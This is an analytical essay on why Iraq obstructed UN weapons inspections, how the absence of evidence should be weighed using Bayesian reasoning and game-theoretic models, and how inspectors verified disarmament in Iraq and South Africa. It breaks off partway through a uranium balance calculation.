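An agreement that depends on inspections has to meet two conditions. Inspections must be intrusive enough that the first state would probably be caught if it cheated, so that cheating does not pay. They must also not reveal so much that the second state would do better to break the agreement and attack. If *r* is the least openness that would reassure the inspecting state and *s* is the most that would still be safe for the inspected one, an agreement is possible only if:

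*r ≤ s*

Suppose the United States needed inspections with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a secret weapons programme, but inspections with a 60 per cent chance would already reveal enough about Saddam's bodyguards to make a coup attractive. No level of inspection would then be acceptable to both sides.

The limit *r* rises if a state can arm quickly, if the new weapons would greatly change the balance of power, or if weapons work looks like civilian work. The limit *s* falls if inspectors looking for weapons are likely to come across other military secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspectors could watch everything, and both sides would be better off than in an arms race or a war.

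In Iraq, the same people and places held secrets about weapons and about Saddam's personal security. The Special Security Organization had hidden weapons material and also protected Saddam. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Coe and Vaynman report that nearly all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved palaces or security organisations. A former official told the Iraq Survey Group that in late 1998 Saddam kept inspectors out of a Ba'ath Party headquarters because he thought they could pinpoint his location for American bombers.

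The trade-off between transparency and security explains why Iraq denied inspectors access to sites better than it explains why Iraq made false declarations. Telling UNSCOM how much anthrax Iraq had made in 1990 would not have revealed where Saddam slept. The model also assumes that without an agreement Iraq would stay closed to inspectors and try to arm. But the Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam had avoided restarting his main weapons programmes while sanctions lasted, because discovery would have put sanctions relief at risk.

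Coe and Vaynman argue that enough inspectors, permanently in place, would have satisfied Washington, and cite the Iraq Survey Group's search as proof that this was practical. They may be right about weapons Iraq might have been making in 2003, but their argument is less convincing for the weapons it had in 1991, which even the Iraq Survey Group could not fully account for.

### Kamel's defection and the farm documents

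Kamel's defection in August 1995 is a useful test of the four explanations because it forced Iraq to assume that its enemies would soon learn many of its secrets.

Iraqi leaders had been arguing for months over what to admit. In a recorded meeting that May, described by Pauly, Aziz advised Saddam to acknowledge the past biological programme because France and Russia could not defend Iraq while such an obvious gap remained. Kamel warned against revealing that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted making the agents but denied putting them into weapons. Later that month Saddam threatened to end cooperation unless sanctions were lifted.

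Kamel then fled to Jordan, probably because of a feud with Saddam's son Uday, and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence officers. Iraq's leaders did not know what he would say. By 14 August Husam Amin, the head of the National Monitoring Directorate, had listed the programmes Kamel knew about and noted which ones Iraq had declared. According to Pauly, Iraq then disclosed all of them, including the biological warheads and a rushed attempt to build a nuclear weapon after the invasion of Kuwait.

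Iraq also gave up a large collection of documents it had hidden since spring 1991. The Iraq Survey Group reconstructed how this happened. Kamel had ordered the weapons industries to hand their most important technical papers to the security services, which moved them between safe houses. Some nuclear papers travelled back and forth across western Iraq in a railway wagon. After Kamel fled, a colonel in the Special Republican Guard received orders to move the main collection out of Baghdad and burn it. His men had burned about a quarter of it in nearly two days when new orders arrived, because somebody had decided to blame Kamel. That night a convoy took the remaining boxes to Kamel's chicken farm, along with metal bought for enriching uranium.

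About an hour before Ekeus was due to leave Baghdad for Jordan to question Kamel, Amin told him he ought to see some documents at the farm. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as if someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look as though they had been there for years. Iraqi officials gave several accounts of how they had found the papers, which were quickly discredited.

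Pauly's explanation fits this evidence well, because Iraq disclosed much more once it no longer expected to be telling the UN anything new, even though it had not become more confident that sanctions would end. The wish to rebuild fits less well, because Iraq surrendered most of the technical papers it had hidden for that purpose, though by then it may have given up on keeping them secret.

Braut-Hegghammer's dilemma best explains the UN's reaction. The disclosures included a larger effort to put biological agents into bombs, warheads and spray tanks than inspectors had suspected. Iraq added further details in February 1996 and regarded this as a sign of goodwill. UNSCOM instead concluded that Iraq had deceived it for years under the direction of its top leaders, and began searching for documents at places connected with Saddam's closest associates.

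The inspectors had good reason to be suspicious. When a government admits something because a defector is about to reveal it, inspectors learn little about secrets the defector did not know. The inspectors also could not tell what had been in the burned papers. Iraq might have gained more credibility by volunteering something nobody else could have revealed, such as the dumping of anthrax at Radwaniyah, if its leaders had known about it.

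The new searches also made the security problem more pressing, because they took inspectors to palaces and security offices, where Saddam most feared them. Kamel's defection had shown how much Iraq could hide, so the UN now wanted more intrusive inspections. In Coe and Vaynman's model, *r* had risen, but the searches that would have met it were the most dangerous to Saddam.

### How the CIA misread the disclosures

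In an assessment called *Misreading Intentions*, the CIA later reviewed how it had interpreted Iraq's behaviour. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which summarised the assessment, dates it to 2006, while Pauly dates it to 2004. The committee's report first revealed the assessment, according to Arms Control Today's *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports*.

The reviewers concluded that the farm documents had been "a genuine attempt to come clean on programs", although Iraq had tried to save face by blaming Kamel. They also concluded that Iraq's major concealment activities had ended in 1995. Western analysts at the time had instead seen Iraq as a skilled deceiver that would reveal or dismantle a programme only after being caught in a lie.

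The analysts fairly described Iraq as confessing only when caught. Pauly similarly observes that Iraq admitted what it thought its enemies already knew. But the analysts wrongly assumed that such a government must always have something left to confess. By 1995, Iraq's remaining secrets were mostly about weapons it no longer had.

The analysts' reasoning also made their conclusion very hard to disprove. In an earlier report, from 2004, the Senate committee found that the analysts had attributed the lack of clear evidence of weapons to "vigorous" Iraqi concealment. They could therefore take whatever inspectors found, or failed to find, as confirmation that Iraq had weapons.

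After the invasion, the reviewers could better test this belief against captured files and interviews. They argued that concealment on the necessary scale would have left incidental traces in the records, as genocide and the use of chemical weapons had, and they found none. They had not yet examined all the material, and the committee had not checked their conclusions against the underlying intelligence.

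The Iraq Survey Group found that in 1997 and 1998 Iraq was still burning documents and clearing sites before inspectors arrived, which qualifies the claim that major concealment ended in 1995. Some of this secrecy had nothing to do with banned weapons. Security officers hid papers about Saddam's family, prisoners and human rights abuses, and factory directors hid illegal purchases of conventional arms from companies in Russia, Belarus and Yugoslavia. In 2002 the army moved equipment around the country to protect it from cruise missiles, and Aziz said it never occurred to the responsible committee that this would look suspicious. Analysts could not easily tell from photographs what lorries leaving a military site were carrying.

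### The Air Force document

Several motives could combine to make Iraq withhold a document. On 18 July 1998, for example, UNSCOM inspectors at the Iraqi air force headquarters found a record of the chemical munitions Iraq had used in the war with Iran, which could have helped them work out how many were left. Iraqi officials first agreed to let the chief inspector copy it, then seized it from the inspector's hands.

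According to Amin, Iraq feared that Iran would use such records to claim compensation for its dead and injured. Aziz said that the paper contained sensitive details of how Iraq had delivered the weapons, and called it a matter of national security. Here, Iraq's worry about Iran made it want to play down its past use of chemical weapons. The bluff theory proposes almost the opposite motive, that Iraq wanted Iran to think it still had them, and neither man claimed this.

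The consequences fit the cheater's dilemma. The inspectors became more certain that Iraq was concealing things. Saddam responded by setting up a committee to purge the weapons industries of records of their old programmes, so that nobody could find another such document. The purge may have prevented further embarrassment, but it also removed evidence that could have supported Iraq's account.

The four explanations therefore conflict less than they appear to. Iraq's wish to rebuild explains much of what it hid from 1991 to about 1993. The lack of any promised reward helps explain why it stopped cooperating in 1998. Fear for Saddam's safety explains the disputes over palaces, and frightened subordinates explain some of the gaps that remained after orders to cooperate.

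Two of the disagreements are real, and one of them concerns Iran. The Iraq Survey Group and the Senate committee thought that doubt about the weapons was useful to Saddam in dealing with Iran, while Coe and Vaynman, like Pauly, reject this as the reason for Iraq's resistance. The recordings of Saddam's meetings contain no evidence that it was. That is not conclusive, since he kept many of his plans to himself, but he was frank about other sensitive matters in the same meetings.

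Scholars also disagree about whether war was avoidable. Coe and Vaynman think Iraq would have accepted full inspections if they had not endangered the regime, and that this would have reassured the United States and prevented the invasion. Pauly's evidence suggests that from the late 1990s the United States wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found. If so, even inspections that posed no danger to him would not have prevented the invasion.

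### The return of inspectors in 2002

The assurance dilemma implies that a government will refuse to make concessions if it expects punishment whatever it does. In November 2002 Iraq had little reason to trust American promises, yet it let the inspectors back in. Pauly acknowledges that the theory fails this test, but notes that Iraq had no weapons programme left to give up.

Fear of invasion is the obvious reason Saddam accepted the resolution, and Russia and France were also pressing him to do so. But he seems to have hoped for more than a delay. According to a former senior officer interviewed by the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam told officials in December to cooperate completely and expected the UN to report on 27 January that Iraq had done so. The Republican Guard was to hold an "open house" for inspectors day or night and show them its battle plans if they asked. Amir al-Sa'adi said that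 by mid-to-late 2002 Saddam had concluded that sanctions were bound to collapse. If so, he may have expected relief even without US agreement, because other governments were losing interest in sanctions.

The other explanations also fit these orders poorly. A leader bluffing Iran would be unlikely to invite inspectors to look everywhere. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that Iraq should have stayed closed if no safe agreement was available, but Iraq eventually agreed to surveillance flights and private interviews. Saddam may have judged that refusing inspections had become more dangerous than accepting them.

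Saddam's security services still assigned as many as five minders to each inspector and radioed warnings so that he could avoid the inspection teams. He once left a presidential site by the back gate as a team arrived. An official who had worked with the inspectors said that interviews with scientists had been one of the regime's main worries, even though it had no weapons to hide, because it saw any meeting with foreigners as a threat.

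The government also seems to have been unsure what its own forces had. In January 2003 Amin told Republican Guard commanders to sign statements that their units held no banned weapons, and the commanders set up committees to check for anything left over from the old programmes. This uncertainty is easier to understand if, as Braut-Hegghammer argues, Iraq's leaders had trouble monitoring their subordinates.

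Iraqi officials doubted that cooperating would prevent a war, and the American side gave them reason to. President George W. Bush had said in an interview in April 2002, "I have made up my mind that Saddam needs to go." In March 2003, according to Pauly, he said privately that American forces would enter Iraq even if Saddam left the country. When Blix and ElBaradei urged Iraqi officials to be more forthcoming over dinner in Baghdad in February 2003, Amin answered, "You cannot help us, because this war is going to happen."

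## Whether a negative can be proved

In January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that inspectors could not close a file just because Iraq could not prove a negative. Many people go further and think nobody can ever prove one. The journalist Tom Standage (2011), in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*, compared demanding proof that a technology is harmless with demanding proof that there are no black swans. However long you search, one may exist somewhere you haven't looked.

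The saying that you can't prove a negative is false as a general rule. In *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005), the philosopher Steven Hales lists weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, along with unicorns and Bigfoot, among the things whose absence people wrongly think is impossible to prove. In an essay for Skeptic magazine, Hales adds that logicians can prove the basic law that no statement is both true and false, which is itself a negative. Mathematicians also prove negatives, such as that there is no largest prime number.

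Proofs of that kind are no use to a weapons inspector, who deals in facts about bunkers and shells and can never be completely certain of any claim about them, positive or negative. Hales argues only that people can prove a negative as well as they can prove anything else. "This bunker is empty" and "there is nothing in this bunker" are the same claim, and an inspector would check either by going inside. The difficulty of proving a claim depends on how much there is to check.

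### Bounded and unbounded negatives

"There are no missiles in this building" is a bounded negative, because an inspector can list the rooms and open every one. A missile is too big to overlook, and guards at the doors can stop anyone from moving one into a room already searched. Once the inspector has searched every room and found no missiles, the claim is about as certain as any claim about the physical world.

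The claim "There are no banned weapons anywhere in Iraq" is unbounded for practical purposes, because Iraq covers more than 430,000 square kilometres and trucks can move weapons around inside the country or across its borders during a search. Some of the weapons would also have been small. The 10,000 litres of anthrax that worried UNMOVIC would have fitted into ten of the steel tanks that Iraq had built to carry biological agents.

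Inspectors can sometimes get around this by counting objects instead of searching places. Iraq had imported 819 Scud missiles, and if inspectors can establish what happened to each of them, they don't need to search the desert for Scuds. But this works only if the list is complete. The Soviet Union had supplied the Scuds, so inspectors had a source outside Iraq for the total. They had no comparable way to prove how many chemical and biological warheads there had been, because Iraq had made those itself. UNSCOM accounted for nearly all of the 45 warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed in secret, but the Iraq Survey Group wrote that it could not be sure there had been only 45.

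Proving the absence of an intention is harder still. In Arthur's *On Disproving a Negative* (2002), Brian Leiter, a professor of law and philosophy at the University of Texas, doubted that anyone could prove they do not intend to do something. The US government often spoke of Iraq's intention to acquire banned weapons. Inspectors might show that a factory was idle, but not that Saddam would leave it idle after they left.

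### From missing accounts to hidden weapons

Before the war, people often argued that Iraq had not accounted for its weapons and so must still have them. Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. Iraq once had these weapons.
2. Iraq has not shown what happened to them.
3. If Iraq had destroyed them, it would be able to show that it had.
4. So Iraq did not destroy them.
5. Weapons that Iraq did not destroy still exist and still work.
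6. So Iraq has usable banned weapons.

Iraq had once possessed banned weapons, though perhaps not in the quantities that inspectors called missing, and it had failed to show what became of them. The argument that it therefore still had them wrongly assumes that if Iraq had destroyed the weapons, it could prove it. That would be a fair assumption about an army that destroys old shells in the ordinary way, with serial numbers and signatures, but Iraq had destroyed its weapons in secret and kept no proper records. Any weapons that escaped destruction may also have stopped working, as UNMOVIC recognised in the case of botulinum toxin.

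Logicians call this an argument from ignorance, because it treats a lack of proof on one side as proof for the other. People rely on such arguments every day, often rightly, though textbooks usually present them as fallacies. A traveller who finds no Sunday train in the timetable can sensibly conclude that there isn't one, because the timetable would have listed it. The argument is sound when the missing evidence would very probably have turned up if the conclusion were false.

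Opponents of the war could make an argument of the same form, that inspectors had found no weapons, so Iraq had none. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the inspectors were to find weapons that did exist. Both sides were reasoning from an absence, and comparing their arguments requires some idea of how surprising each absence was.

### Putting numbers on an empty search

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, tells you how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Its simplest form uses odds:

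*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if Iraq has weapons ÷ chance of the evidence if it has none)*

Suppose an official is 80 per cent sure that Iraq has banned weapons, which makes the odds 4 to 1. Inspectors then search and find nothing, using a method that would find weapons 70 per cent of the time if there were any. The search would therefore find nothing 30 per cent of the time if Iraq were armed, and every time if it were not. Multiplying 4 by 0.3 gives new odds of 1.2 to 1, so the official's confidence that Iraq has weapons should fall from 80 to about 55 per cent.

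If two more independent searches of the same quality also find nothing, the odds fall to about 0.11 to 1, or a probability of roughly 10 per cent. The table compares these results with the effect of missing records. The numbers are invented for illustration, and every row starts from 80 per cent.

| Evidence | Chance if Iraq has weapons | Chance if it has none | New probability of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
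| One search finds nothing | 30% | 100% | 55% |
| Two searches find nothing | 9% | 100% | 26% |
| Three searches find nothing | 2.7% | 100% | 10% |
| No destruction records, from a state that would have destroyed its weapons secretly | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| No destruction records, from a state that would have kept them | 95% | 10% | 97% |

Missing records are weak evidence that a state like Iraq kept its weapons, because it would probably have lacked the records either way. They would be strong evidence against a state that normally documents everything. When Blix told the Council that records of the quantities must surely remain, he in effect placed Iraq closer to the bottom row. Given what is now known about how Iraq destroyed its weapons, the row above describes it better.

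The fall to 10 per cent depends heavily on the three searches being independent. Suppose that no team would ever think of or be able to reach 15 per cent of the possible hiding places. Repeating the search would not uncover anything hidden there, so even a thousand failed searches would leave the probability at about 38 per cent. To get below that, inspectors need a different kind of search, such as questioning scientists abroad.

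How much a failed search proves depends just as much on what the inspectors are looking for. A search with a 70 per cent chance of finding a missile force might have only a 20 per cent chance of finding a few tanks of anthrax. If the probability that the anthrax existed was initially put at 80 per cent, three failed searches would lower it only to 67 per cent. A single figure for "weapons of mass destruction" therefore hides large differences in how easily inspectors could find each kind of weapon.

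Some people were also too sure at the start for the searches to persuade them. Someone who began 99 per cent certain that Iraq had weapons should still be 73 per cent certain after three failed searches, if each had the original 70 per cent chance of finding them. The American analysts who attributed every failure to skilful concealment were, in effect, assuming that a search had almost no chance of succeeding. On that assumption, the ratio in Bayes' rule is close to one, and a failed search barely changes the odds.

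### The case for putting the burden on Iraq

There is still a good argument for making Iraq prove that it had disarmed. Iraq controlled the sites, the papers and the people, so it could find out what had happened far more easily than inspectors could. If inspectors had carried the burden of proof, Iraq could have gained by burning documents and silencing witnesses. Counting doubt against Iraq instead gave it a reason to share what it knew.

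Iraq had also lied for years. Suppose that a government with hidden weapons would give a false account 90 per cent of the time, and a government without them 60 per cent of the time, to cover up earlier lies or protect its officials. A proven lie then raises the probability of hidden weapons only from 80 per cent to 86. But the lies also made Iraqi testimony much less credible, and testimony was most of what Iraq had left to offer.

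The reply is that a burden of proof can bring out only evidence that exists. Threatening a government that has lost its records will not bring them back. If honest and dishonest governments would both fail a test, failure is very weak evidence of dishonesty. Leiter considered it unthinkable to put such a burden on a defendant in an American criminal trial. The article in Arthur suggested that the best defence of the demand might rest on experience and common sense rather than logic or law.

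Given Iraq's history, it seems reasonable to have kept inspectors in the country until the doubts had shrunk, even if Iraq could not resolve some of them itself. But placing the burden of proof on Iraq did not make it any more likely that Iraq had weapons. An official who concluded that Iraq had weapons because it had failed to prove its innocence was treating a rule for making decisions as evidence.

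### Why a state with nothing to hide might refuse

A refusal to admit inspectors looks like much stronger evidence of hidden weapons than a missing file, because an innocent state could apparently clear its name by letting them in. But letting them in may harm the state in ways that have nothing to do with weapons.

Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, analyse this as a game between two enemies. One country would like a nuclear bomb and decides in secret whether to build it. If it has not built one, it can prove this by opening its facilities, since inspections in this model work perfectly. Its enemy has spies who report either "bomb" or "no bomb" and are right more than half the time. The enemy most wants no bomb and no attack, but it would rather attack by mistake than leave a real bomb alone.

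The enemy does not know how much the other country's government would lose by allowing inspections. Some governments would lose little, but others would lose so much standing at home or among their neighbours that they would rather be bombed than inspected. Jelnov and colleagues show that the enemy can therefore end up attacking a country that has no bomb, even when both sides act sensibly and the enemy's spies correctly report that there is none, because the country still refuses to open its facilities.

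The attack makes sense to the enemy because the enemy cannot be sure that its spies are right. If it was 80 per cent sure at first that there was a bomb, and its spies are right 80 per cent of the time, then after they report "no bomb" there is still a 50 per cent chance that there is one.

A refusal is stronger evidence that a state is armed when fewer unarmed states would also refuse. Suppose that armed states always refuse and that an inspector already puts the probability that a state is armed at 80 per cent. A refusal raises that probability to 98 per cent if only one in ten unarmed states would refuse, but to only 82 per cent if nine in ten would. An inspector interpreting a refusal therefore has to consider what the country could lose by complying, other than weapons.

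Jelnov and colleagues think Saddam had reason to avoid openness because he wanted others to suspect that he still had weapons. There is little direct evidence of such a bluff, but the model does not depend on it, since fear for his personal safety would have given him just as strong a reason. The model fits the 1990s disputes over access to palaces better than it fits early 2003, when UNMOVIC was getting into every site it wanted to see.

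One of their results is that an enemy with better intelligence is less willing to attack a country, even when its spies report a bomb there. A country that expects to be caught has less reason to build a bomb, so the enemy has less reason to suspect it in the first place.

An earlier model by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, which Jelnov and colleagues summarise, is more favourable to secrecy. In it, a weak state can refuse inspection to keep its enemy guessing, which may deter an attack without the expense of building weapons. The two models differ because Baliga and Sjöström's undecided attacker strikes only if it thinks the other side is unarmed. Washington argued for war on the ground that Iraq was armed, so Jelnov and colleagues' model is closer to the American case for invasion.

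### Why fear can outweigh weak evidence

An official who calculated a 10 per cent probability that Iraq had weapons might still have wanted a war, because the decision to attack depends on both that probability and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, use this to explain the invasion without assuming either side was irrational. In their model, a weak state can invest in weapons that would greatly change the balance of power, and a strong state can attack first to stop it. If the strong state can see everything, the weak state knows it would be caught and does not try, so there is peace. War becomes possible when the strong state might miss the attempt.

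William Spaniel, a political scientist who criticised the theory, reduces it to a simple game in which each side has to choose without seeing what the other has done. Suppose that a war would cost the strong state 10 units, and that letting the other side arm would cost it 100. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance that the weak state is arming exceeds:

*cost of war ÷ cost of letting it arm = 10 ÷ 100 = 10 per cent*

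In Debs and Monteiro's model, the only stable result is for the weak state to arm 10 per cent of the time and for the strong state to attack some of the time. If the weak state armed more often, the strong state would always attack, and arming would be pointless. If it armed less often, the strong state would never attack, and arming would be safe and tempting. Because the strong state cannot tell whether the weak state is arming, nine out of ten of its attacks hit a country that was not. Debs and Monteiro call such wars "mistaken", and think the invasion of Iraq was one.

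In a blog post about the theory, Debs and Monteiro argue that the attacks of 11 September 2001 made American leaders more afraid of what an Iraqi bomb could do, particularly in the hands of terrorists, and less confident that their intelligence agencies would notice one in time. These leaders also expected fairly small losses in a war against Iraq. North Korea had a real nuclear programme, but it could have inflicted heavy damage on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons, which made war there much less attractive.

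When the feared loss is large enough, a demand for disarmament can turn into a demand for near certainty. In the illustrative game, raising the feared loss from 100 units to 1,000 lowers the threshold for war from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The three failed searches that brought the probability down to about 10 per cent would no longer be enough. Getting below 1 per cent would take five independent failed searches, and no number would be enough if there were hiding places that no search could reach.

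Debs and Monteiro connect the invasion with the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which held that the United States should treat unlikely but disastrous threats as if they were certain. The doctrine goes further than the calculation does, because a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 units is an expected loss of one unit, which does not justify a war that would lose 10. Treating the threat as certain leaves the losses from a mistaken war out of the comparison. The calculation also depends on an honest estimate of the war's losses, and a government that expects an easy victory will set its threshold for war too low.

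Spaniel objects that uncertainty cannot explain why the war began when it did. By mid-February 2003, 100,000 American troops were in Kuwait, Saddam could see that the threat was real, and Iraq was cooperating much more. If Washington had mainly wanted information, it should have taken the chance to negotiate. Spaniel adds that inspections are useful even when they leave doubts, because they close off the cheapest places to build weapons and make any secret programme slower and more expensive.

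Debs and Monteiro reply that Blix's reports were still ambiguous at that point. They also argue that even if Washington had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no weapons programme, fear of missing a future one might have been enough to cause a war. This helps their theory but weakens the idea that better Iraqi evidence could have prevented the invasion, because Iraq could not have proved what it would do in 2010, even if it might in principle have proved what it had in 2003.

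Another political scientist, David Lake, thinks that bias and self-delusion played a large part and that Washington ignored evidence that the programmes had ended. The two explanations are compatible. Debs and Monteiro concede that their approach cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much, and the threshold depends on that judgement.

### What the Iraq Survey Group could conclude

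After the invasion, no Iraqi government obstructed the search for weapons. Charles Duelfer's *Finding the Truth* describes the search by the Iraq Survey Group, which he led from January 2004. The group had about 1,600 people, including support staff, and worked from May 2003 to September 2004. It started from a list of more than 500 suspect sites. When it found no stockpiles there, it turned to captured documents and interviewed hundreds of Iraqis. One FBI agent talked to Saddam for several hours a day over several months. Reports of hidden weapons kept coming in, but almost none led to a discovery, and many were scams by people hoping for a reward.

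The physical search of Iraq was far from complete. Looters had reached many sites first, and the Iraq Survey Group estimated that there were at least 600,000 tons of ammunition. The group's experts fully evaluated less than a quarter of one per cent of the more than 10,000 weapons caches and visited perhaps a tenth of the munitions by weight. The group wrote that it could not rule out "a few large caches" that nobody had found.

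If the group had examined a random tenth of the ammunition, it would have had a 90 per cent chance of missing a single hidden cache, but only about a 12 per cent chance of missing all of twenty scattered ones. Its search was therefore better evidence against chemical shells spread among army units than against one secret store. In practice the group chose likely sites instead of searching at random. From 104 ammunition sites around Baghdad, it picked 26 near artillery that could fire chemical rounds and near a type of water truck that analysts associated with decontamination. It checked reports and images of these, then visited eight. This selection should have improved the odds of finding chemical shells, but the signs it relied on came from the same pre-war intelligence that had wrongly pointed to large stocks.

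The interviews were probably more informative. In a March 2005 note published with the Iraq Survey Group's final report, Duelfer reasoned that with so many people from the programmes available for questioning, somebody would probably have given a concrete sign of any surviving capability. This is an argument from ignorance, but a fairly good one, especially since people could make money by talking. It is weaker for those who feared prosecution, as some detainees did.

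Duelfer was much more cautious about documents. Saddam often gave sensitive orders orally or left subordinates to guess his wishes, so Duelfer thought the absence of written orders was not evidence either way. In the message that opens the Iraq Survey Group's report, he suggested that "we recognized no evidence" might be more accurate than saying the group had found none. That caution makes sense for a leader's plans but applies less well to a stockpile, which needs guards, bunkers and lorries and so should leave more traces than a spoken order.

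The group's confidence varied with the weapon. The findings collected with *Regime Strategic Intent* state without qualification that Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991. The findings on biological weapons are less certain. They say Iraq "appears to have destroyed" its undeclared weapons and "probably" the remaining bulk agent, but the group had no evidence to document that the destruction was complete. One Iraqi official had kept seed stocks, the cultures used to start production, until the group recovered them in 2003. The claim that nothing was left was therefore literally false, though the seed stocks were far less than an arsenal.

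The group admitted that its account of the secret destruction of chemical weapons relied heavily on one man, Mahmud Bilal, and called this a weakness. It also failed to establish what had happened to 550 missing mustard gas shells. Most officials said that a fire near Karbala had destroyed them by accident. But Huwaysh, the former head of the weapons industries, said that the Special Republican Guard still had all of them at Suwayrah in early 2003, and that a committee had decided to declare them. Another senior official, Amir Rashid, remembered the committee discussing the shells, but said the discussion was about burned ones. Husam Amin, who had dealt with the inspectors, remembered no discussion of Suwayrah.

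In October 2004 Duelfer told a Senate committee that he could not definitively answer some of the questions about retained stocks. He added, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, "it's my judgement that retained stocks do not exist."

The final additions to the report, published in April 2005, did not change the finding that Iraq had had no banned weapons or active programmes, as Kerr noted in *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain*. In his March note, Duelfer wrote that any surprise would most likely be biological, because such work needs only small facilities, but he judged it very unlikely that a mobile biological weapons plant remained undiscovered. The group had stopped visiting sites the previous November because the visits had become too dangerous. For the same reason, it suspended plans to investigate reports that Iraq had moved weapons material abroad before the war, and that question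 stayed open.

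## Disarmament claims that inspectors could and could not confirm

Like Iraq, South Africa disarmed in secret and then asked to be believed. It took apart six nuclear devices before telling anyone they had existed, and the IAEA accepted its account less than six months after the announcement. In Iraq, the IAEA got much closer to a firm answer on nuclear weapons than UNSCOM and UNMOVIC did on chemical and biological ones. Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013 but never persuaded inspectors that it had declared them all.

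### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a state declares that it has 100 kilograms of enriched uranium in a vault. Inspectors can check whether the declaration is correct by weighing the uranium and testing samples. The declaration is complete only if the state has no other enriched uranium, which inspectors cannot confirm by looking in the vault.

The IAEA used to concentrate on whether states' nuclear declarations were correct. After Iraq turned out to have a secret nuclear programme and North Korea's declaration came into doubt, the agency's staff began discussing how to check that nothing was missing. Demetrius Perricos, one of its senior inspectors, recalls this change and says "correctness is not good enough" in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations with inspectors recorded by PNNL, a US government laboratory.

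### Iraq's nuclear programme

Iraq lied to the IAEA as well as to UNSCOM, but the IAEA still uncovered most of the nuclear programme and dismantled it. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA removed all the weapon-usable material that it knew of, and the last highly enriched uranium left for Russia in February 1994. Five years later, the IAEA reported no indication that Iraq still had meaningful amounts of such material or the physical capability to make significant amounts itself. It could not be absolutely certain, because Iraq might have hidden material or equipment. UNSCOM said it did not even have a baseline for measuring progress on biological weapons.

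The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the type of uranium atom a bomb needs, as roughly enough for one weapon. In highly enriched metal, that would fill about a litre and a half. The anthrax missing from Iraq's accounts was thousands of times bulkier, yet inspectors found it harder to account for, so size does not explain the difference.

Nuclear disarmament was easier to confirm than chemical or biological disarmament, partly because weapons-grade uranium is hard to make. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and raising that to 90 per cent takes a specialised plant, a lot of electricity and usually years of work. Anyone with a vial of anthrax bacteria and a fermenter can grow more, and a vaccine factory already has fermenters. Nerve agent may decay in weeks, so an inspector who finds none cannot easily tell whether a state destroyed it, let it spoil or never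 made it. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so any that Iraq had in 1991 would still exist.

Iraq could have obtained material for a bomb by keeping old stock, making more or buying some abroad. The IAEA had good evidence against the first two. Most of Iraq's highly enriched uranium was fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for research reactors, so inspectors could compare Iraq's figures with foreign records. Without large plants, Iraq could not have made much since. A purchase abroad was harder to exclude, because a smuggler could carry enough uranium for a bomb in a car.

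This evidence was fairly strong, but it did not end the nuclear investigation. In 1998 some members of the Security Council wanted to declare Iraq free of nuclear weapons, but the United States and Britain resisted. The IAEA said at the end of July that it could not close the file, and the Council rejected a Russian proposal to end the investigation.

When inspections resumed, the IAEA could check whether Iraq had rebuilt its plants in the meantime. On 7 March 2003, ElBaradei told the Council that after three months, inspectors had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He also reported that much of Iraq's industrial capacity had deteriorated, which made a large hidden project less likely.

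The International Atomic Energy Agency examined documents that supposedly recorded a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq and concluded that they were not authentic. It also investigated aluminium tubes that American officials thought were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and found that Iraq had probably wanted them for rockets.

ElBaradei still wanted more time to complete the assessment. The Iraq Survey Group later confirmed that the programme had ended in 1991.

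### South Africa's secret dismantlement

South Africa's nuclear weapons programme was more advanced than Iraq's had ever been. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes the South African programme's history. The country began producing highly enriched uranium at a pilot plant in the late 1970s and completed its first device in November 1979. By the end of 1989 it had six devices and the uranium core for a seventh. On 26 February 1990 the state president, F. W. de Klerk, ordered officials to dismantle them all and melt down the uranium so that South Africa could join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

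The last of South Africa's weapons uranium went back to the country's Atomic Energy Corporation on 6 September 1991, ten days before South Africa's inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect. The agreement required South Africa to list only its current nuclear material and facilities, so an accurate list could leave out the bombs, which no longer existed.

South Africa disclosed the weapons only on 24 March 1993. A week earlier, de Klerk had ordered officials to destroy documents about the programme, and they finished the day before the announcement. Like Iraq, South Africa had disarmed without international supervision and destroyed papers. But it had kept the uranium and much of the paperwork showing its origin.

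This changed what South Africa had to prove. Perricos remembers that the country had melted the bomb material into ingots, put them in a safe, and presented the IAEA with hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium. If that was all the uranium it had ever made for weapons, there could be no hidden bombs. Iraq had no comparable material left that could prove its weapons were gone.

The IAEA therefore needed to know how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant had produced. Enrichment doesn't create uranium-235. It only separates natural uranium into a small amount with more of it and a large amount of leftover "depleted" uranium with less. In principle, inspectors can check production with a balance:

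*uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses*

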